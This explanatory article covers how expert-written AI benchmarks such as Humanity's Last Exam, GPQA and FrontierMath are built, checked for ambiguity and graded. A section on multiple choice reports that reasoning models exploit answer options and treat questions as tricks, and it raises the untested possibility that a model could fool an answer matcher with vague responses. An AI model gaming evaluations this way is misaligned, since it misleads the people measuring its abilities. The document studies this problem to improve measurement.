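# Expert-written AI benchmarks with short, checkable answers: how they are built, checked for ambiguity and graded

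## What these benchmarks are and why they are built

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what the models can do. Some of the hardest benchmarks consist of questions that specialists write about their own fields. Each question has one short answer, such as a number, a name or a formula, and a program can mark a model's response right or wrong. The best documented example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025.

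Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and researchers and policymakers use them to judge how fast the technology is improving. When every leading model answers more than 90% of the questions correctly, the scores bunch together near the top and it becomes difficult to tell which model is better. Researchers call this saturation, and it is the main reason people spend money on writing hard questions like those in HLE.

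### One question taken apart

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are closed-ended, meaning that the question writer settles on one answer in advance and a response is either right or wrong. One sample in the paper, from ecology, is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail. The bone is a sesamoid, a bone that sits inside a tendon, as the kneecap does. It lies in a flat sheet of tendon where the muscle that pulls the tail down attaches. The question writer asks how many paired tendons the bone supports and adds, "Answer with a number."

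The model receives only that text. A complete item consists of the question; an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct (here, a single number); and a rationale, which is the author's written justification for the key. HLE's organisers also required each contributor to label the academic subject and to give a name and institution, so that someone is accountable if the item turns out to be wrong.

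Most of the wording in the hummingbird question is there to leave only one possible bone and one possible count. The muscle and the position on it rule out other sesamoids. The closing instruction rules out a list of tendon names, which would be much harder for a program to match against a key. A reader who knows the anatomy might still wonder whether "paired tendons" means pairs or individual tendons, though a bird anatomist would probably settle on one reading without much thought. Even a small ambiguity like this matters when the grade depends on a single number, because counting individual tendons doubles the answer.

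A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right:

accuracy = correct responses ÷ total items

HLE has 2,500 public questions, so every 25 correct answers add one percentage point to a model's score. There is no partial credit. A model that works out the answer to the hummingbird question from its knowledge of tail muscles gets the same mark as one that correctly guesses a small number.

### What the builders want, and why it is hard to get

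Every question in HLE was meant to be too hard for current models and to have one unambiguous answer that could be verified quickly but not found quickly online.

The questions need to be hard because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. They need to be unambiguous because a model can otherwise lose marks for a defensible answer. If a web search turns up the answer, the score measures the search engine as much as the model. Answers need to be quick to verify because there are so many of them. The organisers' public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 55 results, and 55 models answering 2,500 questions each produce 137,500 responses, too many to pay specialists to read.

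The four aims conflict. Answers are quick to verify only once a correct answer key exists. A program can then compare two numbers almost instantly. Confirming that the key is correct takes an expert in the question's subject, such as hummingbird anatomy, and harder questions have fewer such experts. Keeping answers off the internet makes checking harder still, because reviewers cannot look them up. HLE's rules let contributors draw on unpublished research, so the question's writer may be the only person who can confirm the answer without redoing the work. The organisers also rejected questions that models could already answer, which gave questions with wrong keys a good chance of getting through, because even a correct answer from a model would be marked wrong.

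So a benchmark of this type depends on trust in its authors and reviewers to a degree that a school mathematics test does not.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

HLE was designed mainly with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in mind, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. According to Codesota's benchmark-tracking page *Humanity's Last Exam*, MMLU came out in September 2020 and leading models had passed 90% on it by 2024. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the MMLU paper, is also a senior author on HLE, so HLE is partly an attempt to fix the earlier test. It keeps MMLU's breadth of subjects but asks harder questions.

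GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) appeared in November 2023, between the two. Developers usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions on which, according to Codesota, specialists in the field spend half an hour or more. It too is no longer much use for testing the most advanced models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, scored 94%, and the newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers the test saturated. Scale Labs also no longer treats a good result on MMLU or GPQA as a strong signal of progress.

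FrontierMath, which covers only advanced mathematics, followed in 2024. For a while it looked likely to stay difficult for models the longest of the group, but in 2026 a model came close to a perfect score on its hardest section, Tier 4, as well. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% and uses the word "saturates".

HLE, released in January 2025, was more ambitious than any of these. Phan and colleagues presented it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Its 2,500 public questions cover more than 100 subjects. The nearly 1,000 contributors came from over 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About 14% of the questions include an image that the model has to interpret. Multiple-choice questions, with at least five options each, make up 24% of the set, and the rest require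 the model to produce a short answer itself. The organisers also keep a private set of questions, which they can use to check whether models have memorised the public ones.

*Nature* published the work on 28 January 2026, with the two organisations and a consortium of the contributors as its authors. In that version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the claim to finality has gone. The authors call HLE "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" and mention the name Humanity's Last Exam only to explain the initials. They also give the breakdown by subject:

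| Subject group | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

The authors deliberately emphasized mathematics because they regard hard mathematical problems as a good test of reasoning that carries over to other fields. A model that answered every mathematics question correctly and every other question incorrectly would therefore score 41%.

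### Scores at launch

Phan and colleagues tested eight models for the launch. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lowest, at 2.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 13.4%, but it took only the text questions because it could not read images. Among the models that took the whole test, OpenAI's o1 did best, with 8.0%. Each model received a standard prompt telling it to reason and then give a final answer. Phan and colleagues describe no search or code tools.

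A program that picked multiple-choice options at random and left everything else blank could expect to score up to 4.8% (one in five on 24% of the questions). Some of the launch models' scores, such as 2.7%, were lower than that. This was partly by design, given how the organisers had chosen the questions, and the authors warn against reading much into small movements near zero. The launch table is good evidence that the questions were hard for the models of early 2025, but weak evidence about how those models ranked against each other.

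The authors did not expect the low scores to last, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They left this forecast out of the *Nature* version, in which the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 25.3%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test, the highest score yet recorded according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The forecast was therefore probably early by some months, although a model could have scored just over 50% in December 2025, and one with access to tools may have passed 50% sooner.

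### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, gives the most detailed recent figures. Fable 5.1 answered 60.9% of HLE questions correctly without tools and 65.0% when it could search the web, fetch web pages and run code. Because a model with web access could find answers to a public exam online, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss HLE, had another model review the transcripts, and marked a response wrong when it confirmed that Fable 5.1 had retrieved the answer from such a source.

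Access to a search engine and a code interpreter added 7.0 points to Claude Opus 5's score, 6.0 to Fable 5's and 4.1 to Fable 5.1's, which is less than one might expect. These tools do not fix most of the newer models' remaining errors.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Tools | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | GPT-4o | 2.7% | none described | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE | o1 | 8.0% | none described | Phan and colleagues |
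| HLE, text questions only | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | none described | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE | GPT-5 | 25.3% | none described | *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | unknown | *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | none | Anthropic |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | web search, web pages, code | Anthropic |
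| GPQA Diamond | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | unknown | thezvi |

A laboratory's own score is worth comparing with an independent one. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 57.8% on HLE without tools, nearly five points above the 53% that Artificial Analysis (2026) measured. Refusals may explain some of the gap. Fable 5's safety filters stop it from answering some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it declined 9% of the HLE questions in the independent run. Artificial Analysis passed the flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 53% is a joint result of two models.

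The same issue has a much larger effect on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, another independent tester, measured 93.18% for Fable 5 with the fallback switched on. When it counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56%. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, and it reflects Anthropic's safety policy far more than the model's knowledge of science.

The organisers' own leaderboard is more conservative than Anthropic. The top result at Scale Labs is 54.80%, with a margin of 1.94 points either way, from a standard prompt and with no tools described. The margin is a 95% confidence interval, and the usual formula for a proportion almost reproduces it:

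1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.548 and n = 2,500, this gives 1.95 points, which accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the test. Wrong answer keys and differences in how strictly responses are graded or how much computation a model may use per question could easily shift results by a few more points between testers. Strong models in late 2026 probably get somewhat more than half of HLE right without tools, and up to about two-thirds with them.

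Like the benchmarks before it, HLE is becoming outdated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's methods, lists both GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations. The firm instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on that set and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with scores on the full HLE. Scale Labs is preparing for leading models to reach the "noise ceiling" of the original questions, where faulty items rather than lack of ability keep scores from rising.

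### What a high score would mean

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), by Phan and colleagues, states that a high score would show that a model matches experts on questions with fixed, checkable answers and has "cutting-edge scientific knowledge". It adds that a high score alone would not suggest that the model can do research autonomously or that it is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people in all areas. The *Nature* version keeps this caveat almost word for word.

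A high score on HLE does not show that a model can do research, because somebody has already done the hard part of each question: choosing a problem worth asking, stating it precisely, and making sure that it has an answer. A researcher has to do all of that, and then often has to work for months without knowing whether an answer exists. By 2026 there was some evidence from other sources on whether models can do research. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

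The natural comparison for "expert-level" performance is with a large panel of specialists, each answering only in their own field. The published samples include questions on hummingbird anatomy, Biblical Hebrew syllables and category theory, and no single expert could be expected to do well on all three. A model that scores 60% has broader knowledge than any person, but it may still be well behind the relevant specialist on any given question.

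## Recruiting experts and writing a question with one checkable answer

HLE's organisers recruited question writers through an open call, Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), which went online on 16 September with a deadline of 1 November. Scale AI strongly encouraged writers to be PhD students or above, or to have at least five years in a technical industry job. While preparing the project, its staff had found that undergraduates tended to write questions that were too easy for the models. Their rule of thumb was that a question is probably too easy if a typical undergraduate can understand what it is asking.

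### What the authors earned

Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list. The Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* lists contributors with the number of questions each had accepted.

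About 13,000 questions got past the AI models and reached human reviewers. The prize pool works out at roughly $38 for each of them, so spending a week perfecting one question was a gamble. *Closed-ended questions aren't as hard as you think*, by a writer with a background in mathematics, makes this point. It argues that because most people dislike risk, they will submit several decent questions they already have instead of working on one very good one. The direct evidence for this is thin, coming from about five acquaintances of the writer who had submitted questions.

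Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who had two questions accepted, writes in a 2025 blog post titled *Humanity's last exam* that many other projects prioritised quantity but this one seemed to want the best questions. He kept trying for weeks, starting with undergraduate group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) and moving on to master's-level topics, but he only started to beat the models regularly when he reached his PhD subject, modular representation theory. He stresses that some of his master's topics were harder than this but more widely taught, and that the models did much better on hard, popular topics than on obscure ones.

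Both accounts are believable because contributors could earn both cash and authorship. The cash went to a small number of outstanding questions, while authorship required only one accepted question, and a better position in the author list required several.

GPQA's makers paid for time instead. One of them wrote in an NYU blog post that the total cost was about $120,000, excluding the post author's salary, and that pay averaged almost $100 an hour. According to the post, each question took roughly 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two experts to try to answer, and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts to try. That comes to two hours, or about $200 per question.

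HLE's prize pool also comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, but all of its prizes went to question writers, while three-quarters of the time that GPQA paid for went to people answering someone else's question. GPQA's question writers knew that two colleagues would soon attempt each question, so they had good reason not to leave out an assumption.

*QuALITY* (2021), an earlier reading-comprehension test, tied writers' pay directly to clarity. Writers earned $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most checkers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most got it wrong when answering at speed. On average, 4.2 questions per passage earned the bonus. HLE had no equivalent bonus; its judges could award prizes for quality or novelty, and writers did not have to show that other experts reached the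 same answer.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, hired some question writers as contractors. *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an Epoch AI job advert that fits FrontierMath closely without naming it, offered a full-time rate of $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, with more for harder questions. Epoch AI expected this to total about $10,000 a month. The monthly payment makes writers' pay much less uncertain than under HLE's scheme. Applicants needed a PhD-level background in mathematics and some programming skill. Contractors had to review each other's questions and could not store questions on services such as Slack or Google Drive, in case the text ended up in a model's training data. The advert was for at most three people, but more than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024),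 in *FrontierMath*, so many of them probably worked on other terms.

For Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, Epoch AI offered mathematicians a bounty of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. In May 2025, 30 of them met in Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. Epoch AI paid for their travel and expected each to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, tried a question he considered a good PhD-level problem, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. A bounty like this pays for problems that are hard for one model, and later models may find them easier. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 in 2026.

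Good pay did not guarantee correct questions either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision from June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The first sample problem Epoch AI made public contained a formula that made no sense. The reader who found the mistake describes it in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and the problem's author confirmed it.

The GPQA post adds that money does little to attract the right people, because those with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs already. Recruiters therefore depend on experts wanting to contribute. That makes it important to tell contributors who they are working for, which Epoch AI did not do well. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 questions at the core of FrontierMath, and could see all of the problems and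 most of the solutions. Many contributors did not know this, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more transparent with them.

### What a submission contains

The question text in an HLE submission must state every convention the answer depends on, because the model receives nothing else. The submitter also provides either the exact answer or a list of options with the correct one marked. Ardito recalls entering the question and the answer separately, with only the question going to the models. The organisers' software then compared the models' responses with his answer.

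The rationale is for human readers. A reviewer who gets a different answer can use it to find where the two solutions diverge. Without it, the reviewer cannot tell whether the author made a mistake or knew something the reviewer didn't. Reviewers could ask for more detail when a rationale was too brief. In subjects such as philosophy and psychology, they usually checked that it referred to a book, a paper or a standard theory.

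The subject label helps reviewers find questions in their own field and lets the organisers report scores by subject. Contributors could name a subject themselves, which is partly why the list includes classical ballet and chess. The organisers can use the contributor's name to give credit and to contact that person when somebody disputes the answer key.

### The writing rules

Phan and colleagues set out most of HLE's rules in their instructions to reviewers. The central rule is that a question must ask for something precise and have an "objectively correct, univocal answer", meaning one with only one interpretation. Scale AI's call added that other experts in the field should accept the answer. "Which of Bach's fugues is the most complex?" fails because two musicologists could measure complexity differently. Asking how many fugues in a named collection have five voices avoids this problem.

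Authors had to explain any jargon that is not standard in their field. Laboratories and schools of thought often have their own names for things, and a model may know the subject well without knowing those names. This rule is in some tension with Scale AI's advice that an undergraduate should not understand the question. *Closed-ended questions aren't as hard as you think* argues that a hurried reviewer can judge how much jargon a question contains far more easily than how difficult it is. If so, reviewers probably accepted too many easy questions full of jargon and rejected too many hard ones written in plain words.

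Questions about law need a date, such as "as of 2024", because a legislature can change the law after the exam's release. Without the date, a model that answered from the newer law would be marked wrong.

Numerical answers should have no more than two or three decimal places. Two people can do the same calculation correctly and still differ in the fifth decimal place because one rounded an intermediate result or used a more precise constant. Even with this rule, HLE's auditors later found that reliance on rounded values was one of the common ways a question was imprecise.

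Reviewers scored questions that asked for a proof or an explanation zero. A theorem can have many valid proofs, so a program cannot check an ordinary written proof by comparing it with a stored one. Chen (2024) argues in *FrontierMath* that a short checkable answer can stand in for a proof when the solver is an AI. That works for some problems, but requiring such answers leaves out much of what mathematicians do. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) dropped short answers, and eleven researchers shared ten unpublished questions from their own work that call for proofs. Even for its collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI accepts a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

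Partly solved problems are especially hard to turn into closed-ended questions. *Closed-ended questions aren't as hard as you think* gives an example about stable matchings. Two groups of people rank each other as partners, and a pairing is stable if no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners. Nobody knows the largest possible number of stable matchings for groups of size n. Mathematicians have found cases with about 2.28ⁿ and proved that there can't be more than about 3.55ⁿ. A question writer can't ask for the best possible lower bound, because a model might find a better one than the answer key. The writer can't ask for a proof of the upper bound either, because answers can't be proofs. The writer can ask for a case that reaches 2.28ⁿ, but stating the target makes such a case much easier to find.

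Reviewers also gave zero to questions about what is morally right, since no answer would satisfy all ethicists. Authors could still write philosophy questions, for example by asking what a particular philosopher argued and citing the text in the rationale.

Questions had to be original, because a model may have memorized a published answer. Scale AI let university teachers reuse questions from exams they had set, as long as the public had no access to them.

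A few rules keep questions from being hard for the wrong reason. Reviewers fixed mathematical notation and asked question writers to turn images into text where possible, because models often got a question right once they could read it. In the second round, they flagged questions that were difficult only because they needed a calculator or code, which the models tested did not have. A separate rule bans questions about weapons for safety reasons.

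### Revising an ambiguous question

Suppose that a specialist in nuclear medicine drafts this question:

> A patient swallows a capsule of iodine-131 labelled 400 MBq. How much is left after two weeks?

Iodine-131 is a radioactive form of iodine that doctors use to treat thyroid disease. Half of it decays roughly every eight days. MBq stands for megabecquerel, or one million radioactive decays per second. The author's intended answer is 119, from this calculation:

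activity = 400 × 2^(−14 ÷ 8.02) ≈ 119

Another specialist could defend several other answers. The author can exclude them in five steps.

1. Fix the convention. The body excretes iodine, so "left" could mean what remains after decay alone or after decay and excretion together. Adding "counting radioactive decay only" excludes answers such as 106, which is the result if the body also gets rid of half its iodine every 80 days.

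2. Fix the date. A pharmacy labels a capsule with its activity at a particular time, and the patient may not take it until later. Suppose that the label applies to noon on 2 June 2025 and that the patient swallows the capsule at noon on 4 June. Asking for the activity at noon on 16 June excludes 100, the activity two weeks after the patient swallowed it.

3. Fix the unit. "How much" could refer to activity or to mass, and some hospitals measure activity in millicuries. Asking for the activity in megabecquerels excludes 3.2 (in millicuries) and 26 (in nanograms), both of which correctly describe the same iodine.

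4. Fix the precision. Some references give the half-life as 8 days and others as 8.02 days, which lead to 118.9 and 119.3. If the solver has to round to the nearest whole number, both become 119. This also excludes 120, the answer to two significant figures.

5. Fix the output form. "Answer with a number only" excludes "about 30% of the original activity", as well as the formula itself without a final result.

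The finished question reads:

> A pharmacy labels a capsule of iodine-131 as having an activity of 400 MBq at noon on 2 June 2025. A patient swallows the capsule at noon on 4 June. Counting radioactive decay only, what is the activity of the iodine-131 from the capsule at noon on 16 June 2025? Give the answer in megabecquerels, rounded to the nearest whole number. Answer with a number only.

It is about four times as long as the draft, but easier. A solver no longer has to think about excretion or wonder when the label applies, and can just use one standard formula. Any recent model could do that, so the question would not get into HLE. Someone writing a hard question has to make it hard even when it is clearly worded, for example by requiring a long chain of reasoning or a fact that few people know.

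HLE's published samples contain a similar repair. In Phan and colleagues' version, a question in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, asks how many "natural cotransformations" there are between two objects, F and G. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* adds a sentence specifying which model of "∞-categories" to use and what kind of object F and G are. A chemistry sample specifies the answer format in unusual detail. It asks the solver to classify three steps of a reaction and prescribes the notation for each.

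### Questions that few people can check

Even a carefully worded question is hard to check when only its author can confirm the answer. HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments because Phan and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that is not readily available on the internet. They acknowledge that outside reviewers and literature searches often cannot verify it.

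There is a good case for including questions that rely on unpublished knowledge, because much of what experts know comes from practice. A chemist may have learned that a reaction that should work in theory produces a useless tar, and may never publish the result because journals rarely print failures. An exam based only on published work would miss this knowledge and would be easier for a model with a search engine to pass.

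How much harder an unpublished result is to check depends heavily on the field. Another mathematician can solve an unpublished mathematics problem from the question alone. Ardito writes that in three cases a model came up with a better answer than the one he had in mind, and because the subject was mathematics, he could judge that by reading the model's argument. A reviewer who doubts a laboratory result would have to repeat the experiment, and the outcome might still depend on a temperature or an impurity that the author did not think to mention.

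In the humanities, experts can have the same evidence and still disagree. In HLE's Biblical Hebrew sample, the solver is given the text of Psalm 104:7 and must list the closed syllables, those that end in a consonant sound. The question's writer specifies the Tiberian tradition, a medieval system of pronunciation, and tells the solver to follow the research of Geoffrey Khan, Aaron Hornkohl, Kim Phillips and Benjamin Suchard. One difficulty is the shewa, a sign under a consonant that readers sometimes pronounce as a short vowel and sometimes leave silent. If it is silent, the consonant may close a syllable. Medieval manuscripts have helped researchers work out which shewas are silent, so someone using an older grammar might produce a different list.

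Naming the scholars makes the question more checkable, because the answer now depends on which syllables are closed according to their research. A reviewer can look for it in their publications without settling the wider debate. But "latest research" has no date, so a new paper could change the correct answer. The rule for law questions prevents this problem. The four scholars might also disagree about a syllable, and one disputed syllable is enough to make a whole list wrong.

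Translation questions have a milder version of this problem. Another sample question in the *Nature* version is to translate a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic dialect. Two experts could agree on what the inscription means and still choose different English words.

Leaving out questions like these would make a benchmark easier to check but narrower, and humanities and social science already make up less than a tenth of HLE. A question that depends on one school of scholarship can be easily fixed by naming the school and adding a date, which keeps most of the question's value. Questions from unpublished experiments are harder to fix, because a second expert would need to see the data to check the answer, and HLE required only a written solution.

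## Choosing between multiple choice and short answers

A question with a single answer can be written as multiple choice or short answer. Multiple choice is easy to grade, because a program only has to compare two letters, but a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right letter. A model that has to come up with its own answer is much less likely to be right by luck, but the grader has to decide whether "0.5" and "one half" are the same answer. HLE uses another language model as the grader.

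### The guessing floor

A blind guess on a question with k options is right with probability 1/k. HLE's guessing floor of 4.8% is a fifth of 24%, the share of its questions that are multiple-choice, and so assumes five options on each. Phan and colleagues give five as the minimum, but this does not quite match the public data. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports between 2 and 21 options on the 513 multiple-choice questions without an image. Lists shorter than five raise the true figure and longer ones lower it, so 4.8% is an estimate, not a strict maximum. HLE's organisers encouraged writers to change the number of options when a model picked the right one through faulty reasoning, which may explain some of the longest lists.

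There is a standard correction for guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction c of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score s is

s = c + (1 − c) ÷ k

and solving for c gives

c = (s − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

A score of 34% on a four-option test sounds like knowledge of a third of the material. The correction reduces it to 12%:

(0.34 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.12

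With ten options, the same 34% would be corrected to 27%. The correction is much smaller for high scores. Claude Fable 5's 94% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, becomes 92%. The correction also has less effect on a test like HLE, which mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A model that scored 60% in both formats would lose ten points on the multiple-choice part (assuming five options) but only 2.4 points overall.

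The score from blind guessing also varies from one run to the next. On a four-option test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a guesser would score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of attempts. A score of 30% is therefore weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, but most test-takers have some partial knowledge. A model that could rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guessed, would score 50%. The correction would lower this to 33%, even if the model knew none of the answers.

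### What the wrong options give away

Test designers call the wrong options distractors. A good distractor is false but tempting to someone who half knows the subject, and it matches the right answer in length, style and level of detail. Writing four or more good ones for a research-level question is hard, and poor ones are easy to eliminate.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also pick the can because the other three are hard to dispose of, which suggests that the question is probably about recycling. Only the first route is a serious flaw, since the second takes some knowledge of recycling. *BenchMarker* therefore flags an item only if models can answer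 it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one.

Expert questions can have the same weakness. One sample question published by Phan and colleagues describes a random process on a graph (a set of points joined by lines). The solver must choose which of five classes of graph is "well-behaved", meaning that the process settles down in a particular way on every graph in the class. Option C is the class of all connected graphs, and options B, D and E are narrower classes of connected graphs. If C were correct, B, D and E would be correct too, but only one option can be correct. A solver can therefore rule out C without analysing the process, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%.

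Researchers measure how much the options reveal about the answers across a whole benchmark by hiding the questions and counting how often a model still picks the right option. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had them and half of its test questions if it did not, then tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below applies the guessing correction to their results.

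| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only | Options only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, increasing the number of options per question from four to ten. This lowered the score a model could get by guessing, but made the right answer easier to spot for a model trained to look for it. SuperGPQA, which expands on GPQA with the help of language models, seems to have a similar problem. The MMMU-Pro result is the strangest, because the benchmark's questions are about images and the model saw neither the images nor the questions.

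These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions selected to reveal whether a model was relying on the options. The models showed no sign of relying on them when they could also see the question.

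That result is reassuring about the models of mid-2024, but reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, came later. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. (OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, since it scored 77% without options and could gain at most 23 points.) Guessing should account for some of the gain. A model that scores 60% without options should reach 70% with four of them, because it can guess on the 40% it does not know. Nearly every model gained more than guessing would predict.

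One innocent reason a model might answer a question correctly only when it sees the options is that it works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of such cases for reasoning models. They also replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice for a quarter of four-option questions. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they could no longer count on the right answer being listed. When reasoning models saw the options without the question, they chose the new option 56% of the time, and in their written reasoning they often treated the exercise as a trick question.

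The 30 to 40 points probably overstate the problem. Raman and colleagues used simple text searches to remove questions that depend on their options, such as those containing "which of the following". A program graded the free-text answers. Some of the remaining questions must have been too vague to answer without the options, and a model would lose marks on those regardless of its knowledge.

MMLU-Pro was harder than MMLU to answer from the options alone for most of their models, but easier for the model that Chandak and colleagues trained. Machine-written distractors seem to have a style that a model can learn to recognise from examples but usually doesn't detect without them. This makes such distractors a poor basis for a public benchmark, because developers can train on similar questions, deliberately or not.

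### Comparing multiple choice with answer matching

Answer matching removes the options from multiple-choice questions. The model is given only the question and writes its own response, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as the answer key. Chandak and colleagues tested whether this measures ability better than multiple choice.

They started with MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can reliably check written answers. They compared each grading method with that program, question by question, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

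π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It has the same form as the guessing correction. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Grading method on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the answer key | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
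| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Of the multiple-choice grading errors, 85% were false positives, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer on its own. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But its low π means that it often gave credit for different questions, so a similar total does not show that the individual grades are right.

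MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so the researchers repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where many answers are in words. People graded 800 responses from four models against the answer key, spending more than a minute on each. They also checked whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had only one right answer. The 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both conditions were kept. Recent models that compared responses with the answer key agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, while multiple-choice results again agreed much less.

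On the GPQA Diamond questions that passed this check, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. This is better evidence of the effect of options than the 30 to 40 points from Raman and colleagues, because people had removed the vague questions first. The models were from mid-2025, and current ones would surely do better. Still, the result suggests that removing the options could keep a seemingly saturated multiple-choice test useful for a while longer.

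The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their own answers, while some open-weight models, including WizardLM 2, dropped. A benchmark's format can therefore affect which model looks better.

Answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice, and sometimes less. Models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions because they tended to solve the question first and then go through the options if their answer was not among them. The shorter responses to questions without options saved roughly enough to cover the cost of the second model, which did the matching.

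A matcher that compares responses with an answer key will mark good responses wrong if a question has several correct answers and the key has only one. If a question asks for any graph with a certain property, checking the property directly can be much easier than deciding whether the graph in the response is the same as the one in the key. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague response or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, to make this kind of cheating easier to notice.

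Testers have largely moved away from multiple choice. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current main index is multiple choice. Even HLE-Diamond uses open answers, and the firm now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests.

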